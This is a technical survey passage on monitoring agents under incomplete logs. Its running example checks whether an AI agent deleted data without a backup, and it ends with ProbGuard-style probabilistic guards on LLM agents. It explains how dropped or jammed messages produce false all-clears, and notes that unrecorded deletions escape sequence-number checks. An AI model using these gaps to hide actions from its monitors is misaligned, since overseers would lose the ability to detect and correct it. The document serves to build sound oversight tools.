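"No deletion happened" is not monotone-witness, because the next event the monitor receives could always be a delete. G(d → O k) fails when a delete ran with no backup call before it. That claim is not monotone-witness either, because a late backup record could overturn it. Both an alarm and an all-clear about this property therefore need a complete record of everything before the delete.

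An absence claim can be proved if nodes also send commitments, which are messages stating how many events a node has emitted up to a given time. If every relevant node has sent one and the monitor holds all the events they cover, a finite set of messages proves that no deletion was recorded in that period. No later message from an honest node can undo the proof. Commitments can show that the log is complete, but they don't add hidden facts to it, so the world property G(d → b) remains undecided.

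### No monitor with a deadline can always answer correctly

Kekatos and colleagues ask whether a monitor could have three features at once:

- It is sound if it never reports a violation that didn't happen and never gives a silent false all-clear. This is a report of "no violation" on supposedly complete evidence when a violation has in fact occurred.
- It is decisive if it never answers "unknown".
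- It is available if it always answers by its deadline.

They prove that if messages can take arbitrarily long and an adversary can drop them, no monitor has all three for a monotone-witness property that needs events from at least two nodes. The proof constructs two indistinguishable runs, this time by interfering with message delivery.

Suppose an incident consists of a purge, recorded by a storage service, and a delete, recorded by an agent's tools. In one run both events occur and the adversary drops the purge record. In another run only the delete occurs. The monitor receives only the delete record in both runs, so it is in the same state at the deadline. Since "unknown" is not allowed, it must output either "no violation", which is wrong in the first run, or "violation", which is wrong in the second.

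For the general case, Kekatos and colleagues choose a minimal witness set, meaning that no proper subset of it is a witness set. One of its events is lost from the log in the first run and never occurs in the second. The rest of the argument is the same. A monitor that must be both sound and available therefore needs a third answer, "unknown". A monitor that always answered "unknown" would be sound and available but useless, so they also require a monitor to give the correct definite verdict within a bounded time whenever no event is missing.

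The theorem depends on three conditions, and removing any one of them opens a way out.

The proof relies on some of the evidence having to travel to the monitor. If one node produces all the events in each witness set, a monitor on that node can read them directly, so the theorem requires evidence from at least two nodes. The proof uses the second node only to ensure that no single location has all the evidence. The same two runs also arise when a remote monitor reads a single agent's log over a network and an adversary can drop entries on the way.

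Messages may take arbitrarily long. If every message arrived within a known time, silence beyond that time would be informative, but only if the node was due to send something, since an idle node is also silent.

The monitor has a deadline. Without one, it could wait for late messages, but waiting doesn't help if the adversary has permanently dropped the message.

### Sequence numbers and periodic reports

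A sound monitor must sometimes return "unknown", so it needs a test for when a definite answer is safe. Kekatos and colleagues combine two mechanisms, the first of which is that every node numbers its events consecutively. If entry 4 arrives before entry 3, then entry 3 must exist, but it may be late rather than lost. This check never gives a false warning, but it can't detect the loss of a node's most recent entry, because no later entry reveals the gap.

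To cover that case, each node also sends a periodic report with its highest number so far and the current time. Here is what a monitor could conclude about "no delete before noon" when none of the entries it has received is a delete:

| Entries received | Report from noon | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | highest number is 4 | unknown: entry 3 is missing |
| 1, 2, 3 | highest number is 4 | unknown: entry 4 is missing |
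| 1, 2, 3 | none | unknown: later entries may exist |
| 1, 2, 3 | highest number is 3 | no delete before noon |

If a report fails to arrive by a set time, the monitor marks the node as unavailable. The monitor must run the clock itself, because an adversary who blocks a node's reports also blocks any other signal the node sends. Unlike a gap in the numbers, a timeout can be wrong, since the monitor can't distinguish a slow message from a blocked one.

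After an adversary silences a node, everything briefly still looks complete, until the timeout expires. To avoid a false all-clear in that period, the monitor ties each verdict to what Kekatos and colleagues call the evidence frontier, the latest time up to which it has complete evidence from all nodes. At 12:05 it might report that no violation occurred before 12:03. If a node falls silent, the frontier stops moving and the verdict becomes less current, but it stays correct for the period it covers.

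These reports require little communication. A monitor can't soundly rule out an incident unless every node that could have contributed to it sends at least one message per reporting period, and one short report per period is enough to account for all of a node's events, however many there are.

### Experiments with a drone swarm

Kekatos and colleagues tested the protocol on a simulated swarm of four surveillance drones, using a language model to plan the missions. The monitored rules applied to the whole swarm. They prohibited it from collecting a certain combination of intelligence or exceeding a shared limit on emissions, and they required authorisation before any drone entered a sensitive zone. One run had no faults, in another a crucial message was lost, and in a third an adversary jammed a drone. The runs contained nine incidents in total.

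Separate monitors on each drone gave a silent false all-clear in all nine cases, because no drone had enough evidence to recognise an incident. A central monitor that used whatever messages arrived gave three false all-clears. The full protocol gave none, but it needed both its check for gaps and the monitor's own clock. When the researchers turned off the gap check, the protocol gave one false all-clear after the lost message and none under jamming. Without the clock, it gave none after the lost message and two under jamming.

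They also varied what each drone sent and counted verdicts on the first of the three rules at regular time steps. The "summary" in the table is the periodic report.

| Sent by each drone | Bytes per period | Silent false all-clears | Answers of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| all events and the summary | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| half the events and the summary | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| the summary only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
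| all events, no summary | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the summary reduces traffic by less than 7% and makes about a third of the verdicts dangerously wrong. Leaving out events reduces traffic far more, but the monitor then never detects the incident. Its verdict stays "unknown" throughout, which is unhelpful but not misleading.

Two further experiments concern changes in the monitoring system. In the first, a drone either left the swarm, leaving its sector unwatched, or kept watching while an adversary blocked its messages. A monitor that treated silence as departure and stopped expecting coverage of the drone's sector gave 24 false all-clears. One that treated every silent drone as still a member left open 27 questions that the departure had settled. When drones reported joining and leaving as numbered events, the monitor made neither error.

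In the second, the researchers destroyed a relay that collected messages from several drones, along with the messages it had not yet forwarded. If the relay had assigned the sequence numbers, nothing showed that events were missing, and false all-clears could continue for 22 time steps. If the drones had assigned them, false all-clears could continue for 7 steps, until the affected drone next reported. Attaching verdicts to the evidence frontier removed the false all-clears, but verdicts then lagged by 4.3 steps on average. The monitor could recover the lost events only if the drones kept their own copies until the monitor, and not just the relay, had confirmed receipt.

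These experiments are good evidence about delivery but about little else. The reference verdicts came from running essentially the same property code on the events before transmission, so a badly written rule would have gone unnoticed. The swarm was small, and the researchers simulated the timing in the experiments on reporting, membership and relays. The protocol also relies on nodes to record their own activity honestly. Detecting a deletion that a node performed but didn't record would take an independent witness, because the node uses no sequence number for it, so its log has no gap and its next report declares the record complete.

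## What can assumptions about the environment restore?

Even a complete and authentic log can leave the world property G(d → b) undecided, because it does not record b, the existence of a restorable backup. But people usually know something about how b behaves. For example, a hosting provider publishes how long it keeps backups, and an engineer knows which programs can make them. An assumption expresses this knowledge as a set of possible runs, and the monitor ignores every run outside that set. Henzinger and Sarac note that the knowledge may concern the monitored system, its environment or another monitor.

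Bollig distinguishes white-box models, which reflect an implementation accurately, from gray-box models, which deliberately leave some details unspecified. Assumptions about an agent's environment are nearly always gray-box models. For example, a model of backups can leave the hour of expiry unspecified and still rule out a backup that lasts a year.

### Verdicts relative to a model

The main framework is assumption-based runtime verification, which Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta set out in 2019 in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*. The engineer supplies the assumption as a finite-state model with variables (some of them hidden), a condition on the first state, a rule for which states can follow which, and optional fairness conditions, which require something to happen infinitely often.

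Each observation is a formula about one step. In the backup example, the log entry k becomes k ∧ ¬d, which leaves b undetermined. If a projection function reports a backup at a quiet step, the observation is ¬k ∧ ¬d ∧ b. If the monitor knows only that a step has passed, the formula is "true". The set of visible propositions can therefore change from step to step, which Bollig's fixed observation function does not allow.

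A run is compatible with the observations if the model can produce it and each of its steps satisfies the corresponding formula. As in Bollig's definition, the verdict on a property φ is true if all compatible runs satisfy φ, false if all of them violate it, and ? if some satisfy it and others violate it. Cimatti and colleagues add a fourth verdict, out-of-model (×), for observations that fit no run of the model.

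*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) calls the definite verdicts "conditionally true" and "conditionally false". These are better names, because the verdicts are sure to be correct only if the model allows the actual run.

*Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions* explains that writing the assumption A in LTL and monitoring the single formula A → φ doesn't work, because the monitor can never confirm that A holds. Suppose A is G(b → O k), meaning that no backup exists before the first backup call, and the log starts with d. Under A, b is false at that delete, so the correct verdict on G(d → b) is false. But a monitor for A → G(d → b) must also consider runs in which b is true at step 1. Those runs violate A and so make the implication true, which is why the monitor outputs ? instead of false.

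When nothing is hidden, the single formula A → φ is enough to find the verdict true but not the verdict false, although Cimatti and colleagues suggest that it is enough for both. Let A be the assumption that p occurs at most once, and let φ be G¬p. After one p, every run that satisfies A violates φ, but A → φ is still open because a second p would break A and make the implication true. A monitor therefore needs two formulas to find both verdicts. Under A, φ is certain once A ∧ ¬φ has become impossible, and φ has failed once A ∧ φ has become impossible.

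### Two belief states

The algorithm of Cimatti and colleagues tracks these two possibilities side by side. It adapts the LTL3 construction, which also pairs an automaton for φ with one for ¬φ:

1. Combine each automaton with the model, so that one machine follows the model's runs that satisfy φ and the other follows those that violate it. Discard dead ends as before.
2. Keep a belief state for each machine, and update both at every observation so that they contain only states that fit the log.
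3. Output × if both sets are empty, false if only the set for φ is empty, true if only the set for ¬φ is empty, and ? otherwise.

One of their examples is p U q under the assumption that exactly one of p and q holds at each step. While only p has occurred, the first set contains the continuations in which q eventually occurs, and the second contains those in which p holds forever. When q first occurs, the second set becomes empty and the verdict becomes true. If p and q later hold at the same step, the assumption is broken, so the first set also becomes empty and the verdict changes to ×.

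The software stores the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure for Boolean functions. The time to process an observation depends on the model and the formula but not on the length of the log.

### Resets

Once a monitor has output false for G(d → b), later deletes can't change the verdict, so the monitor can't report further violations. An operator who has dealt with the first violation wants to know about the next one, but restarting the monitor would lose everything it had inferred about the current state of the environment.

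Cimatti and colleagues therefore let the operator send a reset signal along with an observation. The monitor then evaluates the property from that step onwards but keeps the information it has about earlier steps. If the property is again G¬p and the assumption is that p occurs at most once, the verdict is false after the first p. After a reset at a later step without p, the verdict is true, because p cannot occur again. A restarted monitor would output ?, because it would have no record of the first p.

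The algorithm needs only one extra operation. At a reset, it merges the two belief states into the set of all states the system could be in, whether the old question came out true or false. It then moves this set forward one step and splits it again according to whether φ holds from the new position.

If the operator resets the monitor at every step, it evaluates the formula afresh each time. For the formula d → b, it gives a separate verdict on each delete. Kallwies and colleagues study this kind of evaluation, which they call recurrent monitoring.

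### The backup example in stages

Without assumptions, G(d → b) is not even weakly monitorable when b is hidden. We first add the assumption above that no backup exists before the first k. A delete before the first k then violates the property, and the monitor outputs false. Once k has occurred without an earlier delete, b can be true or false at every step, so the verdict stays ? forever. The property is therefore only weakly monitorable.

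Under this assumption, the world property also implies the log property G(d → O k). If every delete has a backup and every backup comes after a backup call, then every delete comes after a backup call. Any violation of the log property therefore also violates the world property, and an ordinary monitor for the log property already finds every violation that this assumption can reveal.

For the second stage, suppose that every successful backup call creates a backup, nothing else creates one, and backups disappear only by expiring. Suppose also that the log records x when the last remaining backup expires. Then b is true exactly when k has occurred and no x has followed the latest k. The monitor can compute b at every step as if it were visible, so the property is classically monitorable and the monitor reports every violation at the step where it happens.

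Few providers write expiries into an agent's log, so in the third stage the monitor again cannot see x and uses time instead. One step is one hour. A backup always exists for its first 24 hours and never exists after 72. Suppose also that the log records successful restores, which are possible only if a backup exists. The table shows what the monitor can conclude if the agent makes a backup at hour 0 and the log then contains one more entry. The last column gives the verdict on d → b after a reset at that entry.

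| Further entry | Do satisfying runs remain? | Do violating runs remain? | Verdict on G(d → b) | Verdict on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete at hour 10 | yes | yes | ? | true |
| delete at hour 50 | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| delete at hour 80 | no | yes | false | false |
| restore at hour 80 | no | no | × | × |

The delete at hour 10 is harmless, but the verdict on the whole run stays ? because a later delete might have no backup. By hour 50, the backup may have expired. By hour 80 it has certainly expired, so a delete then is a violation. A successful restore at hour 80 would require a backup that cannot exist under the model, so no run fits both the model and the observations, and the verdict is ×.

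These conclusions depend only on the age of the newest backup. If the agent makes backups at hours 0 and 40 and deletes at hour 70, the backups are 70 and 30 hours old at deletion. Both may have expired, so having two backups does not guarantee that one still exists.

The property is classically monitorable in the third stage because, after any log that fits the model, 73 hours could pass without a call, and a delete would then make the verdict false. But if the backup expires at hour 49 and the agent deletes at hour 50 and never again, the monitor outputs ? forever, although the run violates the property. So the system is not diagnosable for deletes without a backup. The assumption restores the classification the property had when b was visible, but not the ability to detect every violation. At hour 50 the model supports no definite verdict, though a model with probabilities could support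 an estimate.

The bounds also make forecasts possible. Kallwies and colleagues design monitors that output the smallest and largest number of steps until a condition can hold. Right after a backup, such a monitor could report that b will stay true for at least the next 24 hours, so the agent can delete safely within that time.

### Do stronger assumptions always help?

A stronger assumption leaves fewer runs compatible with any given log, so, like extra visibility, it never makes a verdict less specific. It can turn ? into a definite verdict, but it can also turn any verdict into × if it rules out every compatible run.

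Some assumptions help by revealing hidden values and others by predicting the future. Hidden values can also be inferred from later observations. In an example from Kallwies and colleagues, whenever p is true, q is true at the next step. If the monitor observes that q is false, it can infer that p was false at the previous step, even if it never received the value of p.

An assumption about the environment can make an unmonitorable property monitorable. Henzinger and Sarac consider the rule that every request eventually gets a response. They assume that if a second request arrives before the first is answered, no response will ever come again. Under this assumption, two requests with no response between them prove a violation.

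Cimatti and colleagues tested predictions on 55 specification patterns from Dwyer and colleagues' collection, assuming that a proposition s can become true at most twice. Under this assumption, G(p → Fs) is monitorable. Once s has become true twice and is false again, the next p is a violation because no s can follow it. The assumption made eight such patterns monitorable. For fifteen patterns, including some of those eight, the monitor could reach a verdict earlier. However, only five patterns showed a difference on more than 50 of 500 random traces.

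Henzinger and Sarac's definition of monitorability under an assumption A matches Bollig's definition of monitorability for a given system when A is the system and every event is visible. Safety and co-safety can also be defined relative to A. A property is safe relative to A if every run in A that violates it has a finite prefix such that every run in A starting with that prefix also violates it. Every property that is safe or co-safe relative to A is monitorable under A, and so is every Boolean combination of such properties.

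Yet a stronger assumption can destroy monitorability. One example is the property that *a* never occurs and that, from some point on, *c* always holds. Without assumptions, this property is monitorable because an *a* at any time violates it. If we assume that *a* never occurs, the property depends only on whether *c* always holds from some point on, which no finite trace can determine.

The same thing can happen in the third stage of the backup example. Suppose the engineer also assumes that the agent deletes only within 72 hours of its latest backup. This excludes every log on which the monitor could output false. A delete in the first 24 of those hours is harmless, the monitor cannot determine whether a later one violates the property, and more deletes may always follow. The verdict is therefore ? on every remaining log, and the property is no longer even weakly monitorable. No verdict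 on a remaining run has become less specific, but the assumption excludes the runs that had definite verdicts. By contrast, a property that is safe relative to A stays safe, and hence monitorable, under every stronger assumption.

Assumptions can also save memory. Henzinger and Sarac consider the rule that a trace of 0s, 1s and 2s may at no point contain more 0s than 1s, or more 1s than 2s. A monitor needs two counters to check this rule, but only one if another monitor already guarantees that the 0s never outnumber the 1s.

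They also show how to construct, for any property, one assumption that makes it safe, another that makes it co-safe and a third that makes it monitorable. For GFa, which requires a to occur infinitely often, the first assumption is GFa itself, the second is its negation, and the third allows no runs. Under the first, the monitor outputs true before the run begins, because the engineer has assumed the property the monitor was supposed to check. A useful assumption has to come from independent knowledge of the environment.

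### Experiments with hidden faults and uncertain times

In one of the 2019 experiments, a conveyor belt carries bottles past two filling stations to a final position, where every bottle must contain both ingredients. A hidden fault can stop a station from filling a bottle. In one run, the fault occurs at step 4. A monitor with a model of the factory reports a violation at step 6, because the bottle cannot be filled later in the model. A monitor without the model reports it at step 10, when the unfilled bottle reaches the final position.

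The 2021 work allows models with numerical variables. In its example, the monitor sees a water heater's temperature and "on" command, but not its heating state or any faults. While heating, the water warms by 10 to 20 degrees per step until it reaches 100, and it cools by the same amount when the heater is off. A fault switches the heater off permanently. The property requires the water to reach 100 degrees after every "on" command. If the monitor reads 0, then 20, then 10 degrees, it can infer a fault from the drop and output false. Without the model, no finite log could prove the property true or false.

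With a deadline of seven steps, the monitor can also predict a failure. If the water is still below 40 degrees after four steps, it can't reach 100 by the deadline, because it gains at most 60 degrees in the remaining three. These inferences are slow to compute. On a log with only three observations, the fastest version of the software needed between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds for the two properties.

For systems with real-valued time, Cimatti and colleagues write the assumptions as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks that restrict when each transition can occur.

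The earlier example requires an a within 10 time units and no b within 20. When b is hidden, the monitor cannot reach a verdict even at time 30. It can if we assume that no b occurs in the first time unit or within 10 time units after any a. Under this assumption, the three a's that the monitor observed, the last of them between times 15 and 16, rule out any b until at least time 25, so the monitor can output true at time 16.

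Another of their experiments closely resembles the third stage of the backup example. A machine on a conveyor belt normally takes 8 to 10 time units for a task, but after a hidden, permanent fault it takes 7 to 9. A task that takes less than 8 units proves a fault, but if it takes between 8 and 9, the machine could be either normal or faulty.

Uncertain timestamps make single tasks even less informative, but the monitor can combine evidence from several. Suppose a normal task lasts at least 8 units. The first task starts at time 1 and ends between times 8 and 10. The second starts between 10 and 12 and ends between 16 and 18. Taken alone, the second task could be normal, lasting from 10 to 18. But if there was no fault, the first task ended at time 9 or later, so in the model the second started at 11 or later and lasted at most 7 units. Since that is below the minimum, there must have been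 a fault.

In a simulation of 1,000 faulty runs, each timestamp had an uncertainty of 2 time units. In 93 runs, the monitor found the fault after only two observations, and the slowest detection took 77 observations. Repeated tasks make this possible by giving the monitor a series of measurements, which the backup monitor can't get from a single delete at hour 50.

Another test measured how much earlier the monitor reaches a verdict with the model. Ten events follow one another at intervals of 50 to 100 time units, and the last must come within 675 units of the first. If the eighth event comes 580 units after the first, the last can't come before 680, so the monitor can already report a violation. With the model, the monitor reached a verdict before the tenth event in 522 of 1,000 runs. Without it, the monitor did so in 33 runs, and only because the deadline had already passed.

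In these tests, concurrency slowed the monitor much more than hidden events did. In a chain of 100 events with 40 hidden, the monitor took at most 0.116 milliseconds per observation. In another test, several jobs competed for two shared resources. With two jobs, the model had 14 states and the slowest response took 0.1 milliseconds. With nine jobs, it had 14,336 states and the slowest response took about 1.3 seconds. This slowdown matters for agents because databases, schedulers and other programs run concurrently in their environments.

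### What if the assumption is false?

The experiments provide good evidence that a correct model helps, but almost none about the effects of a wrong one, because the runs in the 2019 pattern tests and the real-time simulations came from the assumptions. In the 2021 speed tests, random traces could break the assumption, but their purpose was to make the monitor produce all its verdicts, not to measure how often a wrong model misleads people.

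A wrong model of the environment can lead to a definite but wrong verdict. The third stage assumes that a delete leaves existing backups alone, but on Railway, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. If an agent there backs up a volume and wipes it 10 hours later, the monitor classifies the delete as harmless, although the backup was deleted with the data.

The verdict × gives no warning in this case because it appears only when no run of the model fits the log, and a backup followed by a delete 10 hours later does fit. The real run produces the same log as a run that the model allows, so no monitor reading this log could detect the mistake.

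Even when × does appear, it may come too late. Suppose the agent deletes at hour 80 and a restore succeeds at hour 81. The monitor outputs false at the delete and × at the restore, but by then someone may have acted on the false alarm. Verdicts of true and false are therefore permanent except that they can still change to ×. A reset can't repair this, because both belief states are empty and so is their union.

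× also does not identify the cause. The restore at hour 81 may have succeeded because a backup lasted longer than 72 hours, a scheduled job made a newer one, or the logger lost a backup entry. Kallwies and colleagues regard a broken assumption as a sign of a severe error in the whole monitoring setup, which is sensible when any part of the setup could be at fault.

An engineer can limit the damage by checking which parts of the assumption each verdict depends on.

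| Verdict on the delete | What it depends on | Example of how it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| harmless at hour 10 | each backup lasts at least 24 hours and survives the delete | the delete also removes backups |
| violation at hour 80 | only logged calls make backups, and none lasts more than 72 hours | a scheduled job made a backup at hour 70 |

An engineer who trusts only the first row's assumptions can still identify harmless deletes, and one who trusts only the second row's can still report violations. Wider bounds are safer but can leave more deletes undecided. If the engineer replaces 24 and 72 hours with 12 and 168, the monitor can still identify the delete at hour 10 as harmless but can no longer decide the one at hour 80.

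Software errors are a separate problem. Version 1.9.1 of NuRV, the tool that implements this framework, fixed a serious bug in the algorithm for infinite-state models that had caused wrong outputs for some rare properties, according to the tool's web page (Fondazione Bruno Kessler, *NuRV*, 2023). *Assumption-based Runtime Verification* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2022) describes how engineers can export generated monitors as models and verify them with a model checker. This can show that a monitor handles its assumption correctly, but not that the assumption is true of the environment.

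The objection is a good reason to choose assumptions cautiously, but without any, the monitor for G(d → b) would never reach a verdict. An engineer who can't decide between two models can allow the runs of both. Suppose backups survive a delete in one model and disappear with the data in the other. The delete at hour 10 is harmless in the first model and a violation in the second, so the combined verdict is ?. The delete at hour 80 is a violation in both, so the monitor can still report it. Henzinger and Sarac show that combining two assumptions in this way can make a property unmonitorable even if it is monorable under each separately. They also prove that this can't happen if, whenever a finite trace settles the property under one assumption, no continuation of that trace settles it the opposite way under the other.

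## Can a monitor report a probability instead of "unknown"?

If every backup survives its first 24 hours and none lasts beyond 72 hours, a monitor must output ? for a delete at hour 50. The operator may still want to know how likely it is that the backup had expired. To estimate this, the monitor needs a model of how likely each run is, as well as which runs are possible.

### Hidden Markov models and the forward algorithm

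*Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) describes a monitor that computes the probability that a property holds, given a program's log and a hidden Markov model of the program. The log has gaps because recording every event would slow the program down. In a hidden Markov model, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. The observer can't see the state, only an output whose probability depends on the state.

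The calculation extends the forward algorithm, a standard method for estimating a hidden state. The monitor keeps a weight for each pair of a hidden state and a state of the property's automaton, and updates the weights at every log entry:

1. Spread each weight over the possible next hidden states according to the transition probabilities.
2. Multiply each new weight by the probability that its hidden state produces the entry received.
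3. Move the property's automaton according to that entry.

The probability that the property holds on the trace so far is the weight on pairs with an accepting automaton state, divided by the total weight. The pairs with non-zero weight form a belief state like the ones in earlier sections.

At a marked gap, the monitor again tries every possible entry, but now weights each by its probability. If the number of missing events is unknown, it averages over the possible numbers. If the log doesn't mark gaps, the monitor can allow for a gap after every entry.

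Stoller and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated traces of commands to a Mars rover. They learned a six-state model from half the traces and removed 47% of the events from the other half. They then grouped the test traces by computed probability and compared each group's average probability with the share of its traces that actually satisfied the property. The average difference was 0.02, against 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps. The test favoured the method because the training and test traces came from the same simulator, and because the researchers used the original traces to work out which command each missing event belonged to.

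### The risk of a delete at hour 50

Suppose the only backup dates from hour 0 and, after its first 24 hours, has a 2% chance of expiring in each hour until the 72-hour limit. The hidden state is b. By hour 50, the backup could have expired in any of 26 hours, so the probability that it still exists is 0.98²⁶, or about 0.59, and the risk that the delete has no backup is about 41%.

Now suppose the log also contains a reading of disk usage at hour 40. The reading is "high" 90% of the time if the backup exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Just before the reading, the probability of b is 0.98¹⁶, or 0.72. After a "high" reading, it rises to

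(0.9 × 0.72) / (0.9 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.28) ≈ 0.89.

| | No reading | "High" at hour 40 | "Low" at hour 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of b at hour 40 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Probability of b at hour 50 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Risk of a delete at hour 50 | 41% | 28% | 78% |

The calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to delete whether or not the backup exists. If the agent usually checks the backup before deleting, a deletion is evidence that the backup was there, and the risk is lower.

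When the agent deletes several times, the monitor has to track the hidden state and the property together. Suppose the agent deletes at hours 50 and 60, with no disk reading. If the backup exists at hour 60, it also existed at hour 50, so the probability that both deletes were safe is 0.98³⁶, or 0.48. Multiplying the two separate probabilities, 0.59 and 0.48, would wrongly give 0.29.

The probability that G(d → b) holds over an infinite run is less useful. If the agent keeps deleting, and each delete has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of lacking a backup whatever happened before, a violation is certain eventually, so that probability is 0 from the start. An operator learns more from the risk that one delete, or any delete in the next day, lacks a backup.

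### When can a monitor make errors as rare as required?

A correct probability doesn't guarantee reliable alarms. Without a disk reading, every delete at hour 50 has the same 41% risk of being a violation. A monitor with an alarm threshold below 41% raises a false alarm on every safe delete, and one with a higher threshold misses every violation.

In 2011, Sistla, Žefran and Feng defined monitorability for stochastic systems in terms of these two kinds of error. Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, restate the definition for a finite hidden Markov model whose runs are either good or bad. The system is monitorable if, for every ε > 0, some monitor raises an alarm

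- with probability at least 1 − ε on a bad run, and
- with probability at most ε on a good run.

An alarm is permanent but may be wrong, so these monitors need not be sound. The stochastic definition of monitorability allows rare errors but requires the monitor to catch almost all bad runs. It neither implies nor is implied by the classical definition, which requires that a definite and certainly correct verdict always remain possible, however unlikely.

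Consider a service that is either healthy or permanently faulty. Each response is slow with probability 10% if the service is healthy and 50% if it is faulty. Every finite log is possible in both cases, so a sound monitor outputs ? forever. But suppose a monitor raises an alarm if at least 30 of the first 100 responses are slow. Its false-alarm and missed-fault rates are both below 1 in 10,000, and longer logs reduce them further.

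The opposite happens when S1 and S2 from the diagnosability examples are combined, so that some faults produce a visible signal and others leave no trace. The property "a fault eventually occurs" is then classically monitorable. But if half the faults leave no trace, it is not monitorable in the stochastic sense, because a monitor that raises no false alarms misses that half.

Kiefer and Sistla prove that a system is monitorable exactly when the total variation distance between the distributions of logs from its good runs and its bad runs is 1. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of infinite logs, between the probability that a good run's log is in the set and the probability that a bad run's log is.

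| System | Classically | Distance | Stochastically |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow responses | not even weakly monitorable | 1 | monitorable |
| half the faults leave no trace | monitorable | 0.5 | not monitorable |
| one delete at hour 50, no disk reading | not even weakly monitorable | 0 | not monitorable |
| one delete at hour 50, with the disk reading | not even weakly monitorable | 0.41 | not monitorable |

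In the last row, raising an alarm on every "low" reading catches 51% of the violations but also flags 10% of the safe deletes. The distance, 0.41, is the difference between these two rates. A single noisy reading can't bring both error rates close to zero, whereas each slow or fast response adds evidence about the service.

A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a finite system is monitorable. This result corrects the 2011 paper, which claimed the problem was undecidable. Sistla and colleagues also defined a stricter notion, strong monitorability, in which a single monitor has zero probability of either error. It differs from the strong monitorability defined earlier for fully visible traces. Deciding whether a system is strongly monitorable in this new sense is PSPACE-complete.

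For monitorable systems, Kiefer and Sistla construct monitors that compare how likely the log is on a bad run and on a good run. The number of observations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the error bound, so reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles it. Another version raises an alarm on bad runs with probability 1 and, with probability at least 1 − ε, never raises one on good runs. Exact sums are often impractical when the state includes continuous quantities such as speed, so Sistla's group uses particle filters, which track a random sample of possible states (CPS-VO, *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*).

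*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) classifies traces as safe or unsafe by their risk under the model, rather than by what really happened. A missed alarm is an unsafe trace without an alarm, and a false alarm is a safe trace with one. If a risk of 41% counts as unsafe, an alarm at hour 50 is correct by this standard even if an inspection later finds the backup. The standard tests whether the monitor follows the model, which helps find errors in the monitor but gives no evidence about the model.

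### Protocols with missing messages

A hidden Markov model has finitely many states, so it can't represent a protocol in which, for example, every "push" needs a matching "pop" and the number of pushes is unlimited. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) adds probabilities to a more expressive notation for sets of traces. Each state of the protocol has a probability distribution over the kinds of event that can come next.

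A monitor can calculate the probability of an explanation in two ways. Under the observation semantics, only gaps reduce that probability. The guess semantics also multiplies by the probability of each event the monitor receives. For a translated hidden Markov model, the guess semantics gives the same results as the forward algorithm.

One of Ancona and colleagues' protocols starts with message 1 (probability 0.7) or message 4 (0.3). Message 2 can follow only message 1, and does so with probability 0.6. Suppose the log contains a gap followed by message 2. The explanation that the gap was message 1 has the value 0.7 under the observation semantics and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 under the guess semantics. But if the sender followed the protocol, the missing message must have been message 1, so its probability given the log is 1. Ancona and colleagues keep the value at 0.7 because the sender might have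 broken the protocol by sending message 4 and then message 2. That concern is reasonable, but a proper probability would require an estimate of how often senders break the protocol. An operator should therefore not treat either value as the probability that the explanation is correct.

The method also needs a separate gap for each missing event, and the number of explanations can grow quickly. With two possible events at each gap, ten gaps can produce 1,024 explanations. A prototype exists, but the method has not yet been tested on real systems, nor has its complexity been analysed.

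### Verdicts that measure degree

Some monitors output numbers that are not probabilities. In one quantitative version of LTL, each proposition has a value between 0 and 1, and the value of Gp is the lowest that p ever reaches (strictly, the greatest lower bound). If p is the share of the database that the newest backup covers, a verdict of 0.6 means that coverage falls to 60% at worst, but it doesn't measure how likely that drop is.

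Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, extend monitorability to such verdicts by asking which values a finite trace can rule out. Once coverage has fallen to 60%, every value of Gp above 0.6 is impossible. In their generalisation, a property is a safety property if each value above the true one is ruled out by some finite prefix. The monitor may still never confirm the true value. Suppose the verdict is the largest number in the trace, or infinity if there is no largest. On the trace 1, 2, 3 and so on, the monitor eventually rules out each finite number, but it can never confirm infinity, because the numbers could always stop growing.

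Once the monitor rules out a value, that value stays ruled out, as with the permanent verdicts of LTL3, but a new disk reading can raise or lower a probability.

### ProbGuard: predicting what an agent will do

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a probabilistic monitor for language-model agents, earlier called Pro2Guard. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state of a Markov model. The software estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs in recorded runs. In one example, runs were in the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" 184 times and moved to "stove on" 31 of those times, a probability of about 17%. The software can add 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that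 a transition missing from the sample doesn't get probability zero.

At each step, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

This model is not hidden, because ProbGuard assumes that the monitor can read every fact in the current state. It estimates the future and would be no help with b at hour 50 unless something else supplied the value of b. *ProbGuard* tests the method on simulated household tasks with an agent that runs on GPT-4o mini:

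| Response to risk | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

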